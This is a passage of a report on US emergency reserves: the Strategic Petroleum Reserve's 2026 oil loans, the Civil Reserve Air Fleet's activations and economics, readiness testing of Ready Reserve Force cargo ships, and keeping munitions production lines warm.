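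After Katrina, companies bid for 19.2 million of the 30 million barrels on offer, and the department accepted bids for 11 million, almost all low-sulphur. Storm damage had shut several refineries, which reduced demand for crude. The country also needed gasoline, which the reserve does not store, and other IEA members sent some. In 2011 the department offered only low-sulphur crude, a close substitute for the missing Libyan oil, and sold all of it.

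### What the releases did to prices

Releases probably lower the oil price for a while, but it is hard to establish by how much. The Congressional Research Service judged in *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* that the 2011 sale influenced world prices in the short term but had little or no long-term effect. The Department of Energy is more confident about 1991, and credits that year's swift release with helping to keep the market calm.

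The release may account for only part of that calm. Bush announced it in the same televised address as the first air strikes on Iraq, so prices responded to both at once. No oil left the reserve for another 20 days, so any effect in January must have come from the promise of oil, which can help if it stops companies from hoarding.

One way to estimate a release's effect on price is to compare prices just before and after the announcement, but the 1991 case shows the weakness of this method. Another is to calculate how far the price must fall for the market to absorb the extra oil. From 11 March to 10 July 2026 the reserve released an average of 0.8 million barrels a day, about 0.8% of a world supply of roughly 100 million. Suppose a 10% fall in price would lead consumers to buy more and producers to pump less, by a combined 1% of world supply. The release would then have lowered the price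 by about 8%. If the combined change were 3% of supply, the release would have lowered the price by less than 3%.

The result therefore depends mostly on an assumption about how strongly people respond to prices, which is difficult to measure during a war. The calculation also treats every released barrel as an addition to supply, but a company that borrows oil from the government may draw less from its own tanks. In an exchange, borrowers also have to replace the oil later, which should raise prices somewhat at that point.

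The release was small compared with the disruption. McCartney and Somasekhar reported an IEA estimate that the world's observed oil stocks fell by 246 million barrels in March and April. The US reserve had supplied 17.5 million of those by 24 April, or about 7%. Brent was above $100 nine days after the order, when hardly any of the oil had reached a refinery. That price does not show that the release failed, since it might have been higher otherwise.

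### Lending oil and getting it back

The Department of Energy sold the oil in the 2022 release but lent it in 2026, and borrowers must return it with a premium of 18% to 28% in extra oil, depending on the round. According to the department's announcement of the final awards, *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026), borrowers will return more than 216 million barrels, starting early in 2027. About 44 million of those barrels are premium, or 26% of the amount lent. After Hurricane Ivan in 2004, refiners returned a premium of about 4%.

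The department values the extra barrels at more than $4 billion and says they cost taxpayers nothing. This overstates the gain, because the government lent oil when it was expensive and will get it back when it may be cheaper. It could instead have sold 100 barrels at $100 each and, if the price later fell to $80, bought 125 with the proceeds. A loan of 100 barrels at a 25% premium also returns 125. If the price falls below $80, selling and buying back would have produced more oil than the loan.

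The main advantage of lending oil rather than selling it is political. Selling oil and buying it back later works only if the department can keep the proceeds, and Congress took back $10.4 billion after the 2022 release. Companies that borrow oil repay it in oil, which Congress cannot easily spend on something else.

Putting 216 million barrels back into the caverns would take about 16 months at the filling rate that the department estimated for December 2025, or about 11 months if Big Hill can also fill at its design rate. Borrowers can also be slow to repay. Refiners repaid the last of the Katrina loans in the spring of 2007, about a year and a half after they received the oil. Once all the oil is returned, the reserve should hold roughly 460 million barrels, far below the administration's goal of 680 million.

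Trump has said that the government will fill the reserve "for nothing", and in August he said it would use Venezuelan oil. Experts who spoke to Yahoo Finance expect refilling to be complicated and expensive, and say it may take years, according to Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026).

### The gap before the oil returns

The reserve held 270.5 million barrels on 27 November, 3,000 barrels above the record low of August 1982, according to Jeles. The EIA expects the stock to bottom out a little above 240 million barrels early in 2027. The law bars certain limited drawdowns when the stock is below 252.4 million barrels, but the president could still order a release for a severe supply interruption.

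A second release as large as this year's would leave about 70 million barrels, which the administration says is the minimum it needs to manage the caverns safely. Andy Lipow, an oil consultant, thinks the reserve is already approaching its minimum operating level, and other analysts expect withdrawals to slow as the caverns empty. If Lipow is right, much of the remaining oil would be hard to use in an emergency before the borrowers repaid their loans.

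## The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and capacity promised by private firms

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a group of American airliners that their owners have promised to the US military for emergencies. The government owns none of the aircraft, and they carry ordinary passengers and parcels until it activates the fleet.

The programme dates from the Korean War. When the war began in June 1950, the military's air transport service could send only 100 of its 295 aircraft to the Pacific, and it had to charter 66 airliners in the first weeks. Chenoweth (1993), in *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*, a RAND study for the Air Force, explains that the government created the fleet because signing contracts with the airlines had taken too long. President Truman issued the founding order in 1951. Airlines now agree to the terms before an emergency, so the military can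 ask for an aircraft within 24 hours without negotiating first. The US Space Force has since copied the arrangement for satellite services in its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve.

### What each side promises

To join the international part of the fleet, an airline must commit at least 40% of its suitable aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's August 2021 fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. It must also keep four cockpit crews for each aircraft. Under the contract in force in 1990, those crews could not include military reservists, presumably because the armed forces might have called them up in the same emergency.

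In return, the airline gets a share of the military's peacetime flying. Chenoweth reports that the airlines offering the most useful aircraft, especially wide-body cargo jets, received the most business. The military can often use every cargo jet it can get, and airlines own fewer of them than passenger jets. Airlines may also pool their commitments and bid as a team, according to Air Mobility Command's *Air Force Announces CRAF Contracts valued at over 2.3 billion*. In 1990, team members decided among themselves who would fly what.

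Other government business depends on membership. An airline must join the fleet, or get a letter saying that its aircraft are unsuitable, to sell tickets to federal employees under a program that covers more than 13,000 routes, according to the government's notice of the *FY25 City Pair Program Award*. G2Xchange, a site that follows federal contracts, lists seven airlines that won this business for fiscal year 2026, including American, Delta and United.

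The military checks an airline's safety before signing a contract with it, because the checks would take far too long in an emergency. The airline must have flown comparable commercial services for a year and hold full certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A team of military pilots and mechanics then inspects its aircraft, training and maintenance. Once the airline has a contract, officials review its safety record and finances every six months, and experienced pilots sometimes ride in the cockpit.

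When the military activates the fleet, the airlines keep flying and maintaining their aircraft with their own staff. Air Mobility Command, the Air Force branch that runs military air transport, decides what each flight carries and where it goes. The airliners stay out of high-risk areas, so military aircraft, trucks or trains take the load the rest of the way.

The military can activate the fleet in three stages, so that it takes no more aircraft than it needs. The table lists the current purpose of each stage and the number of aircraft in it in July 1990, shortly before the first activation. Each total includes the aircraft in the stages above it.

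| Stage | Purpose | Aircraft committed, 1990 | Time allowed, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Minor regional crises and disaster relief | 38 | 24 hours |
| II | A major war | 187 | 24 hours |
| III | National mobilisation | 506 | 48 hours |

In 1990, the time allowed ran from the military's notice of a mission until the aircraft and crew reached the loading point. Airlines now have 24, 48 or 72 hours, depending on the stage, so the longest allowance is a day longer than it was in 1990. The first delivery takes longer than these limits because ground crews must then load the aircraft and it must cross an ocean.

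### Fleet size and the cost of the promise

General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, which runs the programme, told the Senate in March 2026 that 29 airlines were under contract, the most on record (Reed, 2026, *Statement of General Randall Reed*). He said activation would add 253 aircraft for flights between regions of the world. With the aircraft for shorter and domestic flights, the total is about 450, or 7% of the US airline industry's 7,000 aircraft, according to the Mitchell Institute (2025), an air-power think tank that wants a larger fleet. The military has about 550 transport aircraft of its own.

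The charter contract that ran from October 2024 to September 2026 had a face value of $4.0 billion, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Oct. 1, 2024* (2024). That is about $2 billion a year. The face value is the most the military could order, not the amount it spent, and it excludes ticket sales to federal employees.

The $2 billion buys flights, most of which the military would have to buy from someone even without the programme. Airlines in the fleet carry more than 90% of the military's passengers and 40% of its cargo on an ordinary day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). The holding cost is therefore only what the military pays above the price it would get in open competition, plus the cost of inspections and staff.

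U.S. Transportation Command's *FY25 Award* (2024) covers peacetime charter flying and support of the reserve in the same 30 contracts, with no separate price for the airlines' promise, so the premium can't be read directly from the award. The premium could also vary by route, since only airlines that join the reserve can compete for most of the work. At the contracts' ceiling, an average premium of 5% would put the holding cost at about $100 million a year, and 10% would put it at about $200 million.

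Either figure is small compared with the cost of owning the aircraft. David Atkinson, the programme's manager, told the magazine that a new aircraft costs $150 million to $200 million. Buying 253 of them would cost $38 billion to $51 billion, and interest at 4% would add $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year, not counting pilots' pay. Many of the committed aircraft are old and worth much less, so these figures overstate the saving, but probably not by enough to change the comparison.

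The military's costs rise sharply when it activates the fleet. Its spending on international flights by these airlines rose from $536 million in fiscal year 1990 to $1.93 billion in fiscal year 1991, the year that included most of the Gulf War airlift.

### The Gulf War activations

After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the United States began sending troops to Saudi Arabia, and some airlines volunteered aircraft. On 11 August the military warned the airlines that it might activate the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. On 17 August it activated Stage I for the first time, which gave it 17 passenger and 21 cargo aircraft. Airlines were already flying at least nine aircraft of each kind voluntarily.

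There were too few volunteers, partly because insurance for flights to the Gulf had become so expensive. When the government activated the fleet, it took on the extra insurance and fuel costs, and the airlines could no longer refuse to fly.

In the first phase of the airlift, which lasted until November, troop movements by military and civilian aircraft together peaked in August. So the airlift can have taken only a few weeks to reach its full rate, much less time than the oil release of 2026 took.

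Late in the autumn, the military asked the airlines how they would respond if it activated Stage II. The airlines wanted it to wait until after Christmas because holiday parcel deliveries keep cargo jets busy. Some airline officials believed their lobbying had prevented a December activation. The Air Force denied this and said it did not need the extra aircraft until January.

The order to activate Stage II came on 17 January 1991, ten minutes after the air war began and with no warning that day. It nominally brought the total to 77 passenger and 39 cargo aircraft, but the military called up only the cargo jets, which added 18 aircraft to those of Stage I. Volunteers supplied nearly as many cargo jets as the two activations did. The Stage II passenger aircraft became useful in the spring, when the troops went home. The military released the last aircraft on 24 May, nine months after the first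 activation.

Over those months civilian aircraft flew more than 5,000 missions. They carried over 60% of the troops who travelled by air and about a quarter of the cargo. Three airlines flew about a quarter of the missions, and six flew about half.

Signing a contract in advance saves time in an emergency. When the military looked for more cargo aircraft abroad, foreign airlines worried about terrorism and pay, and each wanted its own terms. Officials used the existing American contract as a template and took a few weeks to sign up two airlines, but the war ended before either flew under its new contract.

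### Insurance, crews and cargo

When the military activated Stage I, many commercial insurers cancelled the airlines' policies immediately, and others gave about a week's notice. A new wide-body aircraft cost more than $100 million, so few airlines would fly without insurance.

The government had two insurance schemes, and neither started automatically with the activation. The Department of Transportation's scheme covered losses from acts of war for a fee of $200 per aircraft, and began a week before the order. The Department of Defense's scheme covered other losses from the day of the order. At first, transport officials reportedly asked for up to three commercial quotes for each aircraft and mission, and an airline that swapped one aircraft for another had to repeat the process. Within weeks, the officials began approving several weeks of flights at a time.

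Many airlines discovered only later that the schemes also had gaps. War-risk cover excluded flights between American airports, although aircraft often stopped to refuel or collect more troops before crossing the Atlantic. It also excluded refuelling and maintenance on the ground, even at Saudi airfields within range of Iraqi missiles. Many life insurance policies lapsed in a war zone, so some airlines struggled to find crews until they paid the pilots' higher premiums themselves.

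Airline crews had reason to worry. One flight was refuelling at Dhahran, in eastern Saudi Arabia, when an alert warned of incoming missiles. The crew took off with too little fuel to leave the region and headed for Riyadh, where a second alert sounded as they approached. In the early months, crews received suits to protect against chemical weapons only after landing, although the troops they carried already had them. Some crews turned away from Saudi Arabia when they received no news about the threat during the flight. Airlines resorted to cash bonuses, and managers flew some of the missions.

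Cargo was delayed for more ordinary reasons. Some airlines lacked certification for explosives and other dangerous goods, and the military could not match the loads to the right aircraft. The military sent its own experts to supervise loading, but units on the ground did not always know whether the next aircraft needed one. Staff had to type flight information into the military's tracking system by hand, so aircraft sometimes arrived unannounced when the waiting pallets had been built for a different model. By January thousands of tons of cargo were waiting at airfields. More than half of the civilian cargo missions passed through two east coast bases, Dover and McGuire, where bad weather and shortages of ground equipment held up aircraft that were ready to fly.

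The reserve's flying hospitals were not ready when the crisis began. The airlines had committed 31 aircraft to Stage III for this role, but only one prototype of the kit needed to convert them existed. The manufacturer had built ten kits by the end of the war. The military also had no right to the aircraft without a full national mobilisation. It tried to negotiate for them separately, but the war ended before the parties agreed. The failure did little harm because few Americans were wounded. The Air Force later moved these aircraft to Stage II.

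The airlines also lost commercial business. Government insurance covered a return flight only if the aircraft was empty or carried a military load, so an airline that wanted to carry paying cargo home had to buy its own insurance, which was very expensive if it could be found at all. The military paid peacetime rates and only for completed missions, so an aircraft stuck on the ground earned nothing until the mission was done, even when the military had caused the delay. Some people still suspected the airlines of making excessive profits. The airlines denied it, and Chenoweth had no figures that could settle the matter.

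Several of these faults were cheap to fix. A later contract guaranteed the airlines eight hours' pay a day for each activated aircraft, for up to 30 days. The Air Force connected its tracking system to the airlines' network. In 1992, Congress extended the war-risk insurance to domestic flights, but not to commercial return trips.

### Kabul in 2021

The government activated the fleet a second time in 2003, for the invasion of Iraq, and a third time during the evacuation of Afghanistan. *Civil Reserve Air Fleet Activated to Help with Kabul Evacuations* (Everstine, 2021) dates the third order to 22 August 2021. It covered 18 aircraft: four from United, two from Hawaiian, and three each from American, Atlas Air, Delta and Omni. Reports that the airlines had received a warning appeared only the day before.

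Military aircraft took people from Kabul to bases in Qatar, Germany and elsewhere, and the 18 airliners, which were not to fly into Kabul, carried them on from there. This freed military aircraft for the dangerous part of the journey. It also addressed crowding at the main base in Qatar, which had stopped evacuation flights out of Kabul for about eight hours on 19 and 20 August, according to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It’s Been Activated*.

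More airliners could relieve the crowding only if the next country was ready to receive people. The bases lacked places to process evacuees, and several governments that had agreed to take evacuees were still waiting for their first flights. The airliners could not help people who were unable to get through the crowds and checkpoints to Kabul airport.

The airliners were also only a small part of the effort, and they joined it late. More than 250 military transport and refuelling aircraft moved about 124,000 people in 17 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airlift Aircraft* (2026). The War Zone asked why the order had come only nine days before the American deadline for leaving, when officials had known for months that thousands of Afghans would need transport. Airlines that can respond in 24 hours are of limited help if the decision to call on them takes weeks. Transportation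 Command considered whether the programme needed an overhaul, but a 2023 study concluded that it did not.

### Volunteers instead of activation

Since 2021 the military has tried to get what it needs without ordering the airlines to provide it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the military gave the airlines a classified briefing and asked for help. Five companies volunteered, and by 2024 they were typically landing five or six cargo aircraft a day in Poland. The military held another briefing after the attack on Israel in October 2023 and again got enough volunteers. Atkinson said "we try to avoid" activation when it is not essential, because it hurts the airlines' business.

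The contract probably helps even when nobody invokes it, because it gives airlines a reason to volunteer. An airline that volunteers can choose which aircraft to send, and it knows the military could call up aircraft if too few companies came forward. Inspections, prices and working relationships are also already in place.

The military was still buying flights in 2026. Govly's *Delivery Order for Civil Reserve Air Fleet Services to Atlas Air, Inc* (2026) records a $5.9 million order on 20 February for aircraft and crews based in Kuwait. HigherGov (2026), another site that collects contract records, lists an order of up to $2.1 million for Jordan in the same month and one of up to $3.5 million for Poland in April. All three were ordinary orders under the standing contract, and none required activating the fleet. Twelve days into the war with Iran, Reed told the Senate that the fleet was ready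 for the most difficult demands and described what an activation would add.

### When the bargain stops paying

An airline has a reason to stay in the fleet only while the business it gains is worth more than the aircraft it may have to give up. Let V be its yearly revenue from the government and m its profit margin on that revenue. Let p be the chance of activation in a given year, n the number of its aircraft the military would take, d the number of days it would keep them, and c the profit the airline would lose per aircraft per day, after the military's payments. Leaving aside patriotism and the cost of inspections, the airline gains if

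m × V > p × n × d × c.

A hypothetical airline earns an 8% margin on $60 million of government business, or $4.8 million a year. The government has activated the fleet about once every 12 years since 1990. If the next activation took ten of the airline's aircraft for 270 days, roughly as long as the Gulf War activation, and cost it $20,000 per aircraft per day, it would lose $54 million. Spread over 12 years, that is $4.5 million a year, slightly less than the airline's profit from government business.

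If government business fell by 40%, the yearly profit would drop to $2.9 million and the airline would do better to leave. The same would be true if government business held steady but a boom in air travel raised the daily loss to $30,000, because the expected cost would be $6.8 million a year. The promise is therefore weakest after a long peace or during a commercial boom, and a government might not discover this until airlines failed to renew.

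After the Cold War, the Air Force expected its international business with the airlines to fall by about 40%, from $536 million in fiscal year 1990 to $320 million in 1995, as troops came home from foreign bases. Chenoweth pointed out that with fewer troops abroad, the military would need more emergency airlift but have less peacetime flying to offer airlines in return. Airlines had also just learned that the reserve fleet could actually be activated.

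The airlines did not leave in large numbers. They had 476 aircraft in the fleet in July 1993, only 6% fewer than before the war. The July 2014 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* fact sheet lists 553. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had brought plenty of military business in between, so the expected peacetime slump was too short to test the bargain properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No End in Sight* reports that General Arthur Lichte, then head of Air Mobility Command, said during the Afghan war that the airlines had recovered from an unprofitable spell but that he was unsure what would happen when the fighting wound down.

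The government also offered airlines incentives other than military flights. Chenoweth had described a proposal to pool all federal air travel and reserve it for airlines in the fleet, and the rule on tickets for federal employees now does much the same. Demand for this travel does not shrink when soldiers come home. Other ideas included giving members access to military airfields and helping them win foreign routes. Some airlines suggested that the Air Force carry their parcels at Christmas, but the Air Force did not want to compete in the market or wear out its ageing aircraft.

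The number of long-range aircraft is less reassuring than the number of airlines. The fleet had 393 in 1990, 391 in 2014 and 268 in August 2021, and Reed gives 253 for 2026. The number fell even though the Air Force had raised the minimum share that an airline must commit, which in 2014 was 30% of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of its cargo aircraft. Airlines may have lost interest, but the military may also have asked for fewer aircraft. A classified study in 2020 set the fleet's minimum at the equivalent of 256 wide-body aircraft, and Atkinson said in 2024 that the fleet exceeded it. Reed counts actual aircraft rather than wide-body equivalents, so his figure of 253 is not necessarily below the minimum.

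The fleet has been tested less under high commercial demand. The Gulf crisis depressed air travel in 1990 and 1991, which made passenger aircraft easier to spare. The cargo airlines' request to wait until after Christmas is the best evidence of how they might respond when demand is high. In 2021, the military called only 18 aircraft, few enough for six large companies to absorb.

Supply is now tight for a different reason. Boeing has stopped making the 747, long a mainstay of the fleet, and many of the freighters reaching the market are converted passenger aircraft suited to light parcels rather than heavy military cargo. In November 2026 the head of Air Force mobility warned that manufacturers were producing too few wide-body aircraft, which could make the reserve less dependable, according to Aviation Week's *USAF*. An airline that cannot replace a jet for years loses more by lending it.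 The airlines have also asked to keep fewer than four crews per aircraft, because the armed forces now train fewer of the pilots that airlines used to hire. The Air Force has so far refused.

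## Idle ships with skeleton crews and unannounced readiness tests

The US government keeps its own cargo ships for military emergencies in the Ready Reserve Force, and they must be ready for service within days of an order. Most of them spend the year tied to a pier, where a boiler fault can go unnoticed until someone tries to light the boiler. By contrast, airliners in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet fly almost every day, so their owners soon find out when something breaks.

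The Ready Reserve Force began in 1976 with 30 former merchant ships. The Maritime Administration (MARAD), part of the Department of Transportation, hires commercial companies to maintain and crew the ships. The military pays for the fleet and directs the ships after activating them. It most wants roll-on/roll-off ships, because tanks and trucks can drive straight aboard. One of the largest, the Cape Washington, is 697 feet long and has about 296,000 square feet of usable cargo space, according to MARAD's *Ready Reserve Force* (2026).

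### Fleet size and upkeep

In July 2025 MARAD signed contracts worth $6.2 billion to manage 51 ships, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *President Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Commits $6.2 Billion to Manage* (2025). The shipping news site gCaptain reports that the contracts run for ten years, which works out to $12.2 million per ship per year. That is more than the cost of upkeep alone, because the contracts also cover activating the ships and operating them at sea.

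The reserve's ships averaged 24 years old in 1990. When MarineLink described the fleet after the hurricanes of 2017, its 46 ships averaged 43 years old and were becoming harder and more expensive to maintain. The military has since bought replacements. Reed's 2026 statement to the Senate lists seven, with more than 1.5 million square feet of cargo space in total. On average, each has nearly twice the space of the reserve's roll-on/roll-off ships in 1990.

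The cost of a ship also depends on how quickly it must be ready. GAO's *Ready Reserve Force* (1994) sets out MARAD's plans at the time:

| Time allowed | Crew kept on board | Routine maintenance | Yearly cost per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 10 | continuous, by the crew | $3.12 million |
| 5 days | 2 | twice a year, by contractors | $3.09 million |
| 10 days | none | twice a year, by reserve fleet staff | $2.15 million |

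The ten-person crew adds little to the cost, presumably because it does work that MARAD would otherwise pay contractors to do. Six of the ten maintain the engines and electrical systems. Before the 1991 Gulf War, MARAD spent only about $800,000 a year on an average ship.

### From the order to the loading port

When the military wants a ship, MARAD notifies the company that manages it, and the company has to find the rest of the crew, largely through the maritime unions. About 1,400 mariners served on the 40 ships used for the Iraq war in 2003, or about 35 per ship. A ship with a skeleton crew of ten would therefore have roughly 25 jobs to fill.

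The engineers meanwhile start the machinery and test every system. This is hardest on a ship without a crew, because MARAD has shut down its equipment, sealed its openings and dried the air inside. Such a ship may first need a tow to a shipyard. The company must also make the cabins habitable, get the cargo equipment working and obtain the safety certificates. The ship then goes on a sea trial, which took 24 hours in 1990. The Navy's Military Sealift Command accepts the ship as fully operational once it has a full crew and the required certificates and has finished the trial.

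Once a ship is ready, it still has to sail to the loading port, take on its cargo and cross an ocean. According to a history of the Gulf War deployment published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, MARAD activated all 17 of its roll-on/roll-off ships on 10 August 1990, and the first two reached the Gulf region on 9 September. One of them, the Cape Inscription, had met its five-day deadline, so getting it ready took only about a sixth of the 30 days to first delivery.

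GAO therefore questioned a plan to keep 63 ships at four or five days' readiness. In the Pentagon's own computer model, only 14 of them had to be ready to load by the fifth day. The Army would also have struggled to get its equipment to the ports that fast. At Fort Stewart in Georgia, worn track had limited trains to 10 miles an hour. Moving the other 49 ships to ten-day readiness would have saved about $47 million a year at the costs in the table. Defense officials could not explain the difference between the model and the plan, but maintained that the requirement was valid.

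### Late ships in 1990

The Gulf War was the first large activation of the force, and most of the ships were late. According to the Joint Chiefs' history, 20 of the 62 dry cargo ships under the main transport command were ready on time. Ships with a five-day deadline took 11 days on average, and those with a ten-day deadline took 16. GAO counted a somewhat larger group and found that 25% were on time.

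Nearly every late ship had trouble with its engines or other machinery. Many had hardly run for years, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that 45 of 79 activated ships had not operated since joining the reserve. Congress had repeatedly cut the programme's funding, so MARAD had often accepted ships without starting them and inspecting them fully. Careless shutdowns had also clogged pipes and caused frost damage.

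Poor records slowed the repairs. Officials knew that one of five similar ships had a recently overhauled engine but were unsure which one. Nobody had an up-to-date list of spare parts, and some parts had to come from a factory after the order to sail.

Beaumont, Texas, had no facilities for activating its five-day ships, so tugs took them to other Gulf coast ports. The tow could take two days and the sea trial took another, which might leave one day for repairs. So many ships needed work at once that they had to wait for the shipyards.

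Crews were scarce too. MARAD needed nearly 4,200 additional mariners, and the order came on a weekend in August, when many people were on holiday. Retired sailors came back, the oldest aged 92, and the Coast Guard relaxed some licensing and training rules. Engineers who understood steam were especially hard to find, because commercial shipping had moved to diesel while 83% of the reserve's ships still ran on steam. One ship with a new crew lost power soon after leaving port fully loaded. Tugs brought it back, and shipyard workers who knew the ship had its engines working again within 30 minutes.

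No ship stayed in port because it lacked a crew. But the military had spread the activations over several months and left some of the force idle. The transportation secretary warned afterwards that activating less than half of the country's emergency shipping had nearly exhausted the supply of merchant mariners.

### Better results in 1993 and 2003

MARAD spent more than $1 billion on the force between fiscal years 1990 and 1993, including the cost of the war. It repaired the ships at an average of $5.5 million each and moved many of them closer to shipyards or loading ports. It also put permanent crews on some of the most urgently needed ships and created a computer system to track repairs.

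In 1993 the military activated six ships without warning, and all six were ready on time or early. Five had also served in the war, which allows a direct comparison. The costs below include returning each ship to reserve.

| Ship | Days taken, 1990 (all had 5) | Days taken, 1993 (days allowed) | Cost, war | Cost, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Breton | 5 | 4 (5) | $4.1 million | $1.4 million |
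| Cape Inscription | 5 | 3 (4) | $4.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Cape Isabel | 11 | 3 (4) | $7.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Comet | 15 | 3 (4) | $8.0 million | $0.7 million |
| Meteor | 15 | 4 (4) | $6.0 million | $0.8 million |

The comparison overstates the benefit of the new upkeep system, because the six ships had been idle for an average of only seven months and MARAD had just spent almost $30 million repairing them. GAO attributed the success largely to those repairs, and officials could not say how long the ships would stay in such good condition.

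The Iraq war provided a better test ten years later. MARAD's *Annual Report* (2003) records that 40 ships took part, including 27 that the military activated within two weeks in January 2003. Every ship with a permanent partial crew met its deadline. Two ships without crews missed theirs because they were in shipyards for major machinery overhauls, but both still loaded and sailed in time to meet the military's needs.

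This was a large improvement on 1990, but the military had been activating ships since October, so the January order is very unlikely to have surprised the companies. The force was also smaller, with 68 ships, down from 96.

### The test of September 2019

In late September 2019, US Transportation Command ordered ships to activate in the largest exercise in years. The military calls this type of exercise a Turbo Activation. The ships came from the Ready Reserve Force and a separate group of cargo ships run by Military Sealift Command.

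On 2 October General Stephen Lyons, then head of Transportation Command, said that most of the ships had done "pretty well", although he wanted to modernise the fleet faster (Kreisher, 2019). The command reported in December that 27 of 33 ships were ready for sea within five days (The Maritime Executive, *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet*, 2019). That is 82%, against a target of 80%, so the fleet would have missed the target if one more ship had been late. The Maritime Executive concluded that the results confirmed MARAD's long-standing warnings about the fleet.

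The 82% applies only to the 33 ships that received orders. Even if the command had picked them at random, a sample that small would be consistent with a rate for the whole fleet anywhere from about 66% to 91%. If the command left out ships it already knew were unfit, the 82% would be higher than the fleet's rate.

To estimate how many ships a whole fleet could provide, a planner has to multiply the share that its managers believe is fit to activate by the share of those ships that pass a surprise test. Suppose a fleet has 60 ships and 12 are under repair, so its managers report that 80% are ready. The military then orders out 20 of the remaining 48 without warning, and 16 make their deadline, which is also 80%. The best estimate for the fleet is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which is about 38 ships instead of the 48 reported ready.

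### Why a surprise test finds more faults

A readiness report can include only the faults that somebody has found. On a ship that has not run for a year, a pump with a cracked casing looks the same as a sound one, and the report will list both as working. MARAD schedules regular trials to find such faults by running the machinery. In fiscal year 2003 it held 18 sea trials, most of them lasting 72 hours.

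A scheduled trial still gives the company time to borrow a part from a sister ship or book the one engineer who knows the boilers. It may not be able to do either when 30 ships need parts and engineers in the same week. The oil reserve's test sales have a similar weakness, since a planned sale gives crews time to fix the pumps.

The rules for counting can also raise the reported rate. MARAD gave two ships that were under overhaul in 2003 an "adjusted timeline", and its report for that year lists on-time activation as 100%. Of the 40 ships used for Iraq, four were already at sea when the activations began, which left 36 to activate. Counting the two overhauled ships as late under their original deadlines would give 34 of 36, or 94%. The adjustment was defensible for judging the companies, which could not sail a ship with a dismantled engine, but it is less useful to a general who needs to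 know how many ships will arrive.

The definition of "ready" also matters. Naval News' *US Transportation Command launches major Turbo Activation sealift exercise* describes a standard that requires a ship to have a full crew, habitable quarters and working cargo gear within five days. A sea trial commonly follows, so a ship could meet the standard and then break down at sea.

Surprise tests also leave some things untested. After a later large exercise, during the pandemic, gCaptain's *Turbo Activation Ready Set Sealift* pointed out that the military had not called up every ship of any one class, so each ship that sailed had an idle sister ship that could supply parts and perhaps crew. The exercise was also too short to show whether the country had enough mariners to relieve the first crews, as a long war would require. Some exercises now cover more than getting ships to sea. *TURBO* (Bryson,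 2026) shows Army reservists at the end of one exercise, overseeing the unloading of containers at Newport News, Virginia, in June 2026.

A test can also be harsher than a real emergency if inspectors enforce rules that the government would waive in wartime, as the Coast Guard did in 1990. That probably matters less than the faults that paperwork misses, because a ship with a broken boiler can't sail even if an inspector waives a licence requirement.

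### What a test costs

The five ships in the 1993 comparison cost an average of $410,000 to activate and $390,000 to return to reserve. A test therefore cost about $800,000 per ship, roughly a quarter of the yearly upkeep for a ship on four or five days' notice. Testing 33 ships at that price would cost $26 million, or very roughly $60 million today. Testing the whole fleet would cost more and take every ship out of reserve at once, so the military usually tests a few. In fiscal year 2003 it ran four unannounced exercises with seven ships, and all seven passed. At that rate, a ship in a force of 68 would face a surprise test about once every ten years.

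Companies have more reason to keep a ship ready all year if the order to activate it could come on any day, but that incentive weakens when tests are rare. Tests are also easy to cut. For fiscal year 1994, MARAD requested $136 million for the force, although the Pentagon's plan called for $357 million. MARAD reduced the number of planned test activations from 93 to 32 and put permanent crews on only 11 of the 22 ships that were supposed to have them. Its officials expected no great loss of readiness, but with about a third as many tests, they had fewer chances to check whether they were right.

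## What it takes to keep a munitions line warm

A munitions factory is harder to keep in reserve than a cargo ship because much of what it needs comes from outside the factory. It needs orders, trained workers, tooling (machines, dies and gauges), permits to handle explosives, and qualified suppliers, whose parts the government has already tested and approved. The table shows how much of this is usually present in each state.

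| | Hot line | Warm base | Cold base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Enough to run near full rate | Few but steady | None |
| Trained workers | Full crews | A core crew that can train others | Gone |
| Tooling | In daily use | Working, but partly idle | In storage, worn out or sold |
| Qualified suppliers | Delivering at full rate | Delivering small amounts | Mostly in other business |
| Explosives permits | In force | In force | Possibly lapsed |

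### How long a restart takes

Officials can easily mistake a cold plant for a warm one. After the Second World War the US Army kept 14 ammunition plants open, but they mostly dismantled or refurbished old ammunition and made fertiliser. It padlocked others and gave them no money for maintenance. When the Korean War began in 1950, planners expected to restart the plants they counted as warm in about nine months. It took 15 to 18 months or more, according to *History of the Ammunition Industrial Base* (2010) by Joint Munitions Command, the Army command that looks after the plants. The inactive plants took 22 months, and crews had to clean their way to the machines before they could inspect them. The open plants had workers and electricity, but they had few orders for new ammunition and so were less ready to make it than planners thought.

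In 1941 the Army needed an average of only 9 to 11 months to go from signing a contract to first operations at a new plant. The comparison slightly favors the 1941 plants over the restarts, because Congress had already voted billions for ammunition plants by then. In 1950 officials expected a short war, and the Pentagon cut the ammunition request by $2.4 billion, to $374 million. Machine tools were also scarce. After 1945 the government had sold its surplus tools so cheaply that it undercut the toolmakers it would need five years later.

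Two plants that made rifle and machine-gun ammunition during the Vietnam War allow a cleaner comparison. Lake City, in Missouri, was already running and increased production quickly, from 600 million rounds a year to 2.2 billion by the end of the war. Twin Cities, in Minnesota, was idle until the Army reopened it in 1966, and then had trouble recruiting skilled workers.

### From steel bar to packed shell

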